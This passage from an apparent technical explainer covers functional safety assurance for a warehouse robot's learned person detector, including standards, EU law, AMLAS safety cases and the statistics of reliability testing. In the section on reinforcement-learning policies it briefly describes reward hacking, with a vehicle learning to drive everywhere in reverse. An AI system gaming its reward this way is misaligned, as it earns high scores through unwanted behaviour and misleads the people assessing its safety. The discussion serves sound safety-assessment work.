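IEC 61508 has another scale, in failures per demand, for functions that act no more than once a year, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The warehouse robot's stop acts more than once an hour, so the hourly scale applies, and the target of 1 in 3 million is only SIL 2. A team that used the per-demand scale by mistake could believe the target was better than SIL 4, the top level, which on that scale runs from one failure in 10,000 demands to one in 100,000.

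A more serious misunderstanding is to treat a software level as a measured failure rate, when it reflects the methods used to develop the software. For a relay or a brake, an engineer can calculate the failure rate from parts data, the number of backup channels, and the share of breakdowns that the self-tests catch. No such data exist for design faults in software, so IEC 61508 gives developers tables of methods, such as coding rules, reviews, static analysis and tests with measured coverage, and recommends more of them, and more strongly, as the level rises. A supplier that says its software meets SIL 2 means that the developers used methods considered suitable for that level, not that anyone has counted the software's failures over millions of hours of operation.

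The kneeling-person fault shows that the actual failure rate can be much higher than the performance level implies. Three failures in 240,000 robot-hours is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is in the band for performance level a and too high even for SIL 1. Yet the maker could have calculated the hardware failure rate correctly for level d and written all the code by the recommended methods.

Some of these methods are also of little use for a trained network. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch may contain a fault. A neural network runs nearly the same code for every image, so a single picture of an empty aisle can cover almost all of it. Reviewers can read that code too, but the network's behaviour comes from its weights. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, acknowledges the problem in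 *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It finds that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those the conventional standards recommend, and that developers will have to fill the gap with other safety arguments.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

No single standard covers the whole warehouse robot. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published a new edition of its first part in February 2025. That part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, which somebody else will fit into a workplace. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and may cover the warehouse robots if they count as trucks. For other industrial mobile robots, ISO plans a standard, ISO 26058-1, which was still a working draft in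 June 2026.

ISO 25785-1 is the planned standard for robots that have to balance. ISO was consulting on a committee draft in June 2026, and ZDNet Korea had reported in February 2026 that the working group was aiming to publish in May 2028. The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It would not apply to the wheeled warehouse robots, which stay upright when switched off.

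ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives more direct guidance on trained components. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as the warehouse's person detector, and conventional safety functions that protect people from a machine controlled by AI. It also covers the use of AI to design safety functions. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a team can't comply with it. Its planned successor, TS 22440, will have requirements for the same three uses, and DIN, the German standards body, expects developers to apply them alongside the existing functional safety standards. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If a team says its package follows TS 22440, the assessor should ask which part and which draft. The car industry is further ahead, since ISO (2024) has already published ISO/PAS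 8800 on AI in road vehicles.

European Union law is about to change as well. The new Machinery Regulation, which also applies in Northern Ireland, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess certain high-risk products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

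It is not clear whether this includes the warehouse detector, whose weights stay fixed once the robot is at work. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after they are sold, or also those that learned during development, as most do. A maker that uses the narrower reading may decide it needs no outside assessment, so anyone relying on its declaration should find out which reading it used.

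The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed machinery from the products to which the EU's AI Act applies its high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The regulation still applies from January 2027, so it may apply for up to 18 months without its detailed AI requirements.

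Following a familiar standard may not fill that gap. In the EU, a maker that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) record that officials were reviewing around 670 of these standards for the new regulation. The officials planned to attach restrictions where a standard does not cover a new requirement, and gave AI safety as an example. The warehouse robot could therefore have a valid certificate that gives no legal presumption about its detector.

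### Arguing for a trained component

Because the standards leave so much open, the team has to make its own argument for the detector. Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, offer a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), in which each of six stages produces part of a safety case. Teams often draw the case as a diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence, with the assumptions written alongside. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with made-up figures for a car that has to recognise stop signs.

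In the first stage, the team works out what the system needs from the component, whatever technology the component uses. They start from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames it gets of each, and how much room it needs to brake. They conclude that the detector must find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.

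Successive frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a faded sign once will probably keep missing it. The chance of missing a sign in ten frames in a row is then much higher than 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, which is what it would be if the detector missed 5% of frames at random. If one sign in 20 is faded and the detector never sees those, it can still find signs in 95% of all frames. The warehouse team should therefore set its requirement per person encountered, because a detector could have a good average over frames and still never see some group of people.

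The second stage turns the requirement into something a developer can measure. The York example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors in position, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The detector must reach this score across a range of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and partial obstruction. The team then has to show that 0.90 is enough to meet the original requirement. This is far from obvious, because a detector can miss more signs and still reach the same score by raising fewer false alarms.

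The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, balanced between types of object, and complete enough to cover the conditions in the requirements. The example has six conditions with three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations, although some will be impossible in practice. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove the irrelevant signs. The team also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. The warehouse team would have to add posture to its list of conditions. Otherwise, it could complete this stage with no pictures of kneeling people.

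In the fourth stage, developers train several candidate networks, record why they made each choice, and compare the results on their own test data. In the fifth stage, verifiers who did not develop the chosen network test it on data that the developers have never seen. These data should include difficult cases, such as fog combined with poor light and a partly hidden sign, more often than they occur in normal use. The verifiers may also try to prove some of the network's properties mathematically.

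The sixth stage puts the network into the real machine. In the York example, the car's computer stores the weights less precisely than the development computer, which could make the detector worse. The team therefore repeats the verification on the car's hardware. The team also plans how to monitor the detector in service. Another team, which used AMLAS on a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, discovered a new hazard only during deployment. The system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to go back to its hazard analysis.

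Other groups have applied AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, wildfire alerts and the treatment of sepsis. These projects show that teams can follow the method, but not that it makes products safer. According to Paterson and colleagues, it is still an open question how to set precise measures for the safety requirements and how to justify the choice of data. AMLAS also assumes that the wider safety analysis has set the right requirements for the component, so it would not make up for an analysis that left out kneeling people.

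### Policies trained by reward

AMLAS is for networks that learn from labelled examples, such as the warehouse detector. A policy that learns to steer by trial and error has no fixed set of training examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for such policies and calls the result AMLAS-RL. AMLAS-RL replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate group writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The simulator needs the same scrutiny as training data because it determines which situations the policy encounters.

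The safety case also has to address reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. The researchers give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. A rising reward during training is weak evidence of safety, so the verifiers need to measure the behaviour itself.

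The demonstration uses a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. The verifiers then ran 500 similar trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Starting near the obstacle |
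|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 | 15.94 on average | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | no more than 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet every requirement in the verifiers' random trials, but these mostly confirmed what the developers had already found, since both groups placed the objects in the same way. In the targeted trials, the vehicle failed two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans for training and testing.

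The results also show how a test can fail to match its requirement. The vehicle must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the researchers report only an average, 16. The vehicle could still have spent 30 steps or more there on many trips, so the average doesn't establish that it met the limit even in the random trials. The success rates are also too close to 60% to be conclusive. Chance could easily move the result by two or three percentage points in 1,000 trials, and by about six in 250. The longer time in unsafe zones is therefore more convincing evidence of a problem than the drop to 57.6%.

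### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is only as trustworthy as the search for evidence behind it. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who worked on the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. When BAE handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Preparing the safety case should have been a chance to find the design flaws that led to the fire, but the people responsible treated it largely as paperwork.

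Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), argues that the safety case format itself encourages bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod case was badly done, and that the traditional alternative, checking a product against detailed rules, doesn't help much when nobody has written the rules for a learned detector. Both points seem fair, but neither removes the bias Leveson describes.

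In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose a more practical response, which is to make the team record its doubts. They call a reason for doubt a defeater, and it can apply to the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the warehouse team claims that its robots stop for people carrying cartons, and its evidence is that a test robot did so in all 200 restaged runs. One doubt is that a robot may fail to stop for a white carton in a dim aisle, which would make the claim false. Another is that the test robot may have had different software from the fleet, in which case the runs would not show how the fleet behaves. A third is that the runs may be sound but cover too few kinds of carton to support such a broad claim.

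The team must either answer each doubt with evidence or leave it visibly open. If it has answered two of three doubts, the method gives a confidence of two out of three. That number is not a probability, and it is easy to manipulate. A team that thinks of only two doubts and answers both gets a perfect score, so the assessor should pay more attention to who raised the doubts than to how many the team has answered.

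Bloomfield and Rushby develop the idea further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want the doubts to stay in the safety case after the team has answered them, so that a reviewer can check the answers. They also want evidence that can discriminate between a claim and its opposite, which one can measure by comparing how likely the evidence would be in each case:

$$\frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

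If the claim that the detector no longer misses kneeling people is true, a month without a failure from this fault is almost certain. But such a month also has a 78% chance of happening if the fault is still there, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. An assessor who began by thinking the fault equally likely to be present or absent would still put the chance that it was present at 44% after that month. If the team instead asked 20 people to kneel behind pallets in different aisles, a detector with the fault would almost certainly miss some of them, so a perfect result would be far stronger evidence. The test would take an afternoon, but someone would first have to write down the doubt that the detector might not recognise a kneeling person.

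## What testing can show about failure rates

The warehouse team claims that its safety package fails to stop a robot for a person on at most one demand in 3 million. One way to check this is to put the package through many demands and count the failures. A few days of such testing can establish a modest claim, but establishing the team's claim would take decades.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

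Suppose the package fails on each demand with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then handles one demand without failing with probability $1-p$, and $n$ demands in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$.

A clean test is good evidence only if a package worse than claimed would probably have failed it. For 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials that a package failing at rate $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

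$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, while ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, *n* clean trials support a failure rate of at most about 3/*n*. The team's 200 perfect runs with the carton support a rate of at most 1.5%, or one failure in 67 such encounters. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of 4,602 clean demands to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

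For the warehouse fleet, which meets 1,000 demands a working day, the numbers at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean demands needed | Working time for the whole fleet | Failures a year the claim still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | about 5 hours | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year | 3 |
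| 1 in 3 million | 9 million | 30 years | 0.1 |

Three thousand trials without a failure are still consistent with 300 failures a year. They also provide almost no evidence about the kneeling-person fault, because there is a 97% chance that 3,000 realistic demands include nobody kneeling behind a pallet. Testing away from the warehouse would not be quicker, since a single robot that faced a restaged demand every five minutes, day and night, would need about 85 years to get through 9 million demands.

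The 95% means that a package with a failure rate at or above the claimed value would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular package's failure rate is below that value. Estimating that probability also requires some prior view of how good the package was likely to be.

A good package can also fail the test. One that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of getting through 9 million demands without a failure. An even chance of passing requires a true failure rate of about 1 in 13 million, so a maker that wants to pass has to build a package with a failure rate several times lower than it claims.

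### When the test produces a failure

One failure lengthens the test but doesn't necessarily ruin it. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 after one failure, 6.30 after two, and 7.75 after three. With one failure, a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 trials in total, and the claim of 1 in 3 million needs 14.2 million demands, or 47 fleet-years.

Before testing starts, the team has to decide how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans 3,000 trials, sees one failure and extends the test to 4,744 trials. A package that fails once in 1,000 demands can now pass either with no failures in the first 3,000 trials or with one failure there and none in the extension. This raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and every further extension raises it more.

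These figures also assume that the team does not change the package after the failure. Few teams would leave a known fault unrepaired, and a repair normally means restarting the count. Engineers have tried to avoid the restart with reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the software's reliability after each repair.

The method works for modest claims, but with diminishing returns. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a command and control system. The model's estimate of the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures and repairs to 1,054 after 130. The system had become between three and four times as reliable, but the total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold.

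Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to differences in how often faults cause failures. A fault that causes frequent failures shows up early and gets repaired. The remaining faults cause failures rarely, so they take longer to find and removing them makes less difference. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. Most growth models also assume that every repair works. But a repair that introduces a new fault could make the software worse than it has ever been, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the repaired software for a long time.

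### The case against testing for very low rates

In the early 1990s, the usual example of an extreme reliability requirement was civil aviation's limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it would take to confirm a similar figure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

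Butler and Finelli then checked whether a reliability growth model could shorten the testing. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time and measured how often it still failed. The failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend down to the required rate, assuming ten inputs a second. The program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

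They also rejected the idea of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. The warehouse maker could buy a second person detector from another company and find that it too misses people half hidden by pallets. Showing by testing that the two detectors rarely fail together would take as long as showing that a single detector is very reliable.

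Butler and Finelli's argument does not quite cover the warehouse. They define ultra-reliability as less than one failure in 10 million hours, and the warehouse target, 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per robot-hour, is about four times looser. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. The protective stop acts only 1.25 times an hour. If a simulator could stage a demand in a tenth of a second, it could run 9 million in under 11 days. The number of trials would then no longer be a problem, and the assessor could concentrate on whether the simulated people look and behave enough like real ones.

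Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli by a different route. They asked what someone who began with no opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time $t_0$. Under one way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it also survives a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Suppose an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate. If the program then runs for a month without failing, it has an even chance of running for another month. For the warehouse, 3,000 demands without a failure give an even chance that the next 3,000 will also pass without one, but only a 1% chance of a whole year without a failure. The observer would have to watch ten years without a failure to have even odds of another ten.

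An observer with strong prior grounds for confidence could expect more, so Littlewood and Strigini looked at where such grounds might come from. One possible source is the maker's record. If all of its last *n* products turned out to be good enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, so the new product still has a one-in-ten chance of falling short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Combining the record with a long test free of failures improves the result, but not nearly enough to show a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved such a rate, nobody would know until the product had been in use for a very long time.

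In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever proposed a fixed numerical limit, though other writers had credited them with figures such as 1 in 10,000. They said that how far testing can go depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible on emulators, but this exposed other doubts, such as whether the test equipment was sound and whether it detected failures. The warehouse team faces the same doubt. If its test equipment detects only half of the failures, 3,000 clean trials count as only 1,500 and support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000.

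### What testing has achieved

Testing could support the failure rate claimed for the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The system shuts the reactor down in an emergency, and it was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the software was backed up by a simpler hardware system, for which a lower failure rate could be claimed. The regulators accepted this figure based on how the developers had built the software and analysed its code. Extensive testing on realistic demands supported the figure with high confidence, but only after the reactor had been licensed.

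Some engineers reject such statistics altogether. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that the formula $(1-p)^n$ treats each run of a program like a toss of the same coin, although software retains state between runs and its environment changes. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs and fails when the counter overflows, after 65,535 successful runs. Another is a program that mishandles leap days. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and fails on the morning of 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

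Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the formula. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day test a textbook mistake, because a test of software that depends on the date has to sample dates properly. They think the formula suits reactor protection, where demands are so rare that one is unlikely to affect the next. They agree with Daniels and Tudor that testing cannot confirm the extremely low failure rates required in aviation, but see no reason to give up statistics for the many systems with less strict requirements.

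The defenders have the stronger argument, but the objections make a useful checklist. If the warehouse robots restart every morning during the trial but later run for weeks at a time, the trial won't show whether a detector slows down as its memory fills. A month-long trial of fifty robots also covers only one month's weather, stock and staff. Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508 of how long such a trial must be. For SIL 2, the level that contains the warehouse target, the table gives 30 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. The fleet would need 125 years to accumulate those hours, because the table uses the strictest failure rate in the SIL 2 band.

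### A low failure rate or no faults at all

An assessor can also look for reasons to think that the software has no faults that matter. Most software assurance provides evidence of this kind. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* that software assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, put the search for faults and the counting of failures into one equation. Let $P_{\text{perf}}$ be the probability that a program is perfect, and let $\theta$ be its probability of failure on demand if it is not. The chance of getting through $T$ demands without a failure is then

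$$P_{\text{perf}} + (1-P_{\text{perf}})(1-\theta)^T$$

Over ten years the warehouse fleet meets 3 million demands. If an assessor is sure that the package has a fault and that its failure rate is one in 3 million demands, the chance of ten years without a failure is only 37%. If the assessor instead believes with 90% probability that the package is perfect, the chance is at least 90%, whatever the failure rate would be if it were not perfect. The longer the period, the more useful a moderate belief in perfection is compared with a very low failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of 400 airliners that make 3.6 million flights in 30 years. Even a failure rate of one in 10 million flights would leave about a 30% chance of at least one failure.

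The belief is hard to justify. Bertolino and Strigini think that confidence of 90% or more could be plausible for a very simple program that its makers have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It could also be plausible for one specific kind of failure that a mathematical proof rules out. The warehouse robot's speed limiter might qualify, but its person detector would not, because it has millions of weights and no complete specification.

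A high probability of perfection also gives no indication of how bad the software would be if it did have a fault. The first version of the Space Shuttle's software had a start-up error that would appear more than once in 100 attempts. The guidance system of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Bertolino and Strigini recommend realistic testing even when the argument for perfection is good, because a single realistic test could have exposed the Ariane fault.

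### How clean tests change a belief in perfection

A clean test also raises the probability that the package is perfect. By how much depends on how often it would fail if it were not. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability $q$ that the package is perfect, and otherwise expects it to fail at a rate $p$. After $n$ clean trials, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{perfect after } n \text{ clean trials}) = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-p)^n}$$

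A perfect package is certain to pass, so $q$ appears alone in the numerator. An imperfect one passes with probability $(1-p)^n$.

If the assessor starts with a 50% probability that the package is perfect and thinks an imperfect one would fail once in 1,000 demands, then 3,000 trials without a failure raise that probability to 95%. If an imperfect package would fail only once in 100,000 demands, the same trials raise it to just 51%, because an imperfect package would almost certainly have passed them too. Reaching 95% would then take 300,000 demands without a failure, which is a full year of operation.

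The result also depends on the assessor's starting belief. An assessor may think a learned detector has only a 1% chance of being free of faults that matter in the warehouse. Even if the alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which the test would probably reveal, 3,000 clean trials raise the probability of perfection only to 17%. A team that reports a high probability should therefore disclose the starting belief and alternative rate it assumed.

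### The cost of a small doubt

Assessors can rarely say how likely they think each possible failure rate is, but they may be able to commit to one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that the package fails at most once in 3 million demands". Bishop and colleagues worked out what follows from a single such statement.

Let $y$ be the claimed rate and $x$ the doubt, which here is 1%. The assessor has not said how bad the package might be if the claim is wrong. The most pessimistic possibility is that it then fails on every demand, and that if the claim is right it fails at the full rate $y$. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

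$$x+y-xy$$

With a doubt of 1%, this is about 1 in 100 however small $y$ is, so the claim of 1 in 3 million has almost no effect on the answer. To justify using 1 in 1,000 in a wider safety case, an assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too strict to be useful in practice on its own.

It becomes useful after even a short test, since a package that failed on every demand would fail the first one. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident in a rate of 5 in 10,000. The worst case is 105 in 10,000 before any test and 5.7 in 10,000 after only 50 clean demands. The same calculation for the warehouse, with 99% confidence in the target and 3,000 clean demands, gives a worst case of about 1 in 640,000. This is nearly five times the target, or about one failure every two years, but far better than the 1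 in 1,000 that the test alone supports.

Most of that improvement comes from the assessor's 99% confidence, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for that confidence. If the confidence comes from a hazard analysis that left out kneeling people, the result will reflect the same mistake. More clean tests can bring the worst case below the claimed rate $y$ only if the assessor gives the package some chance of being perfect. In that case, the worst case keeps falling as clean tests accumulate.

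This approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with the test results and the few beliefs an assessor is willing to state. The least favourable case depends on the question, so the answer for the next demand does not carry over directly to the next year. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep operating without failure, which is closer to what the warehouse manager wants to know.

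### Why learned components make this harder

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of real demands. For a reactor, engineers can list the events that should trigger a shutdown and estimate how often each occurs. Nobody has such a list for what people do in a warehouse. This problem is more serious with a learned detector, which can respond badly to details a tester may not think to record, such as a change of camera position. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) names open-ended variability, conditions unlike the training data and compounding errors as the main things that undermine learned robots in use.

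The operational profile can also change because of the robot. Pickers who learn that the new package always stops the robot may start stepping out closer in front of it. The fleet would then face harder demands than those the team used to test the package.

A second problem is that trials often resemble each other. Suppose the team sets up 30 scenes and runs each 100 times. If the detector's response depends almost entirely on the scene, the repetitions add very little, and the 3,000 trials are worth about 30. A perfect result would then support a failure rate of at most 9.5%, not 0.1%. Real cases usually lie somewhere in between. Statisticians measure the similarity of trials within a group by a correlation, $\rho$, and divide the number of trials by roughly

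$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group. With 100 runs per scene and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth about 275, which supports a rate of about 1 in 90. It would be much better to run 3,000 different scenes once each, although this takes far more work.

A test also becomes weaker evidence when the team uses it to train or choose the detector. After a failed trial, teams naturally add the images to the training data and train again. The detector may then pass that trial because it has learned the scene, so the pass reveals little about similar scenes outside its training data. Keeping the test images out of the training data doesn't fully solve the problem if the team uses the test to choose between detectors. Suppose it trains 20 versions, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 demands, and tests each on a separate set of 3,000 demands.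 Any one version has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 64%. If the team ships that version and reports only its score, the evidence looks much stronger than it is. Testing the chosen version on new demands would correct this, provided the team runs that test only once and reports the result either way.

### How developers evaluate learned policies

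Robotics researchers usually want to know whether a new policy works better than an old one, which takes far fewer trials than showing that it rarely fails. In the *Cross-View Action Consistency* experiment with the headphone stand, the improved method raised the number of successes in 30 attempts from 5 to 14. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 2.5% of the time. Thirty attempts each were therefore enough to show an improvement, but its size remains quite uncertain, since 14 successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 66%. Even the improved method's 30 successes in 30 attempts with the laptop lid only support a failure rate of at most 9.5%.

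Researchers can save trials by checking the results as they come in, but if they stop as soon as the difference looks convincing, they will too often mistake luck for a real difference. The warehouse team could avoid this with a sequential test, running the old and new detectors on the same scenes and counting only those where one succeeds and the other fails. The team starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.6 whenever the new detector wins and by 0.4 whenever the old one wins, and stops if the score reaches 20. If the new detector is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. Seven wins in a row would be enough, or nine wins and one loss. The test can show that the new detector is better on these scenes, but it does not estimate how often either one fails, and both could be far too unreliable for the warehouse.

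Simulation offers many more trials, and a smaller number of real ones can correct its errors. The team runs some scenes both in the simulator and in reality, and works out how far the simulator is off on average:

$$\text{real rate} \approx \text{rate in all simulated trials} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in matched trials}$$

Suppose the detector fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated trials. The team also stages 200 of these scenes for real, and the detector fails in 8 of them, compared with 6 in the simulated versions. The difference of 2 in 200 adds one percentage point to the simulated rate, so the estimate is 3%. The real trials alone would give 4%, but these 200 scenes were harder than average, since the detector failed in 3% of their simulated versions. If the real and simulated results differ in only four of the scenes, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from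 380 real trials alone.

This method estimates a failure rate, but a modest number of real trials can't show that the detector meets the warehouse target. Suppose the detector passes all 9 million simulated demands, and the simulator agrees with reality in all 3,000 matched trials. By the same 3/*n* rule, the simulator and reality could still disagree as often as once in 1,000 demands, and each disagreement could be a real failure that the simulator missed. Unless the team has other reasons to trust the simulator, the simulated demands add nothing to what 3,000 real trials would have shown.

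Developers can also train a network on video to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each action, then run the policy inside these predictions. This learned simulator saves engineers from building every object and surface by hand, and it can help them rank policies or notice a weakness. But it is also a trained network, with its own gaps. If its training videos contain hardly anyone kneeling behind a pallet, it may rarely produce such a person, or produce one who looks wrong. If developers trained the detector on the same videos, tests in the simulator could miss the fault they need to find. Failure counts from the simulator need the same correction from real trials before anyone treats them as a rate.

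In a targeted search, an engineer or a program looks for failures by varying the lighting, the camera, the person's posture and the pallet's position, concentrating on the combinations that bring the detector closest to failing. Fei and colleagues did something similar when they moved the camera and the robot arm, as did Imrie and colleagues when they started their vehicle near the obstacle. This is often the quickest way to find a fault. But because the search picks difficult scenes regardless of how common they are, the share of trials that end in failure is not a failure rate. A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the team knows how good the search is at finding faults. The team can check this by running the search on an older detector with known faults.

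A targeted test can support a failure rate for one situation if the team knows how often that situation occurs. Suppose the detector stops the robot for all 20 people who kneel behind pallets in the afternoon's test. This supports a failure rate of at most 14% when someone is kneeling there. If one demand in 100,000 involves such a person, these cases add at most 1.4 failures per million demands, about four times the target for all situations combined. About 90 trials without a failure would bring this down to the target. If pickers kneel there ten times as often as the team thinks, the team would need about 900. A few days spent watching how people use the aisles may therefore help more than many extra trials.

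## Proving properties of a trained network

Supporting the warehouse team's claim by testing alone would take the fleet 30 years of demands without a failure. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs nobody has tried, and it holds no matter how often each input occurs in real use. For some questions, a computer can find one in seconds. But someone first has to define the set of inputs and state exactly what must never happen, which can be harder than finding the proof.

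### What the team has to supply

Suppose the learned policy receives the distance to the nearest person from the detector, along with the robot's speed, its heading and a few other numbers. The team wants to prove that the policy commands full braking whenever the reported distance is less than a metre. The set of inputs is every combination of readings with a distance below one metre and the other values within their physical limits, and the property is that the output commands full braking.

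A program called a verifier takes these two definitions and the network's weights. It may prove that every input in the set has the property, or find one that doesn't, which engineers call a counterexample. It may also run out of time before doing either.

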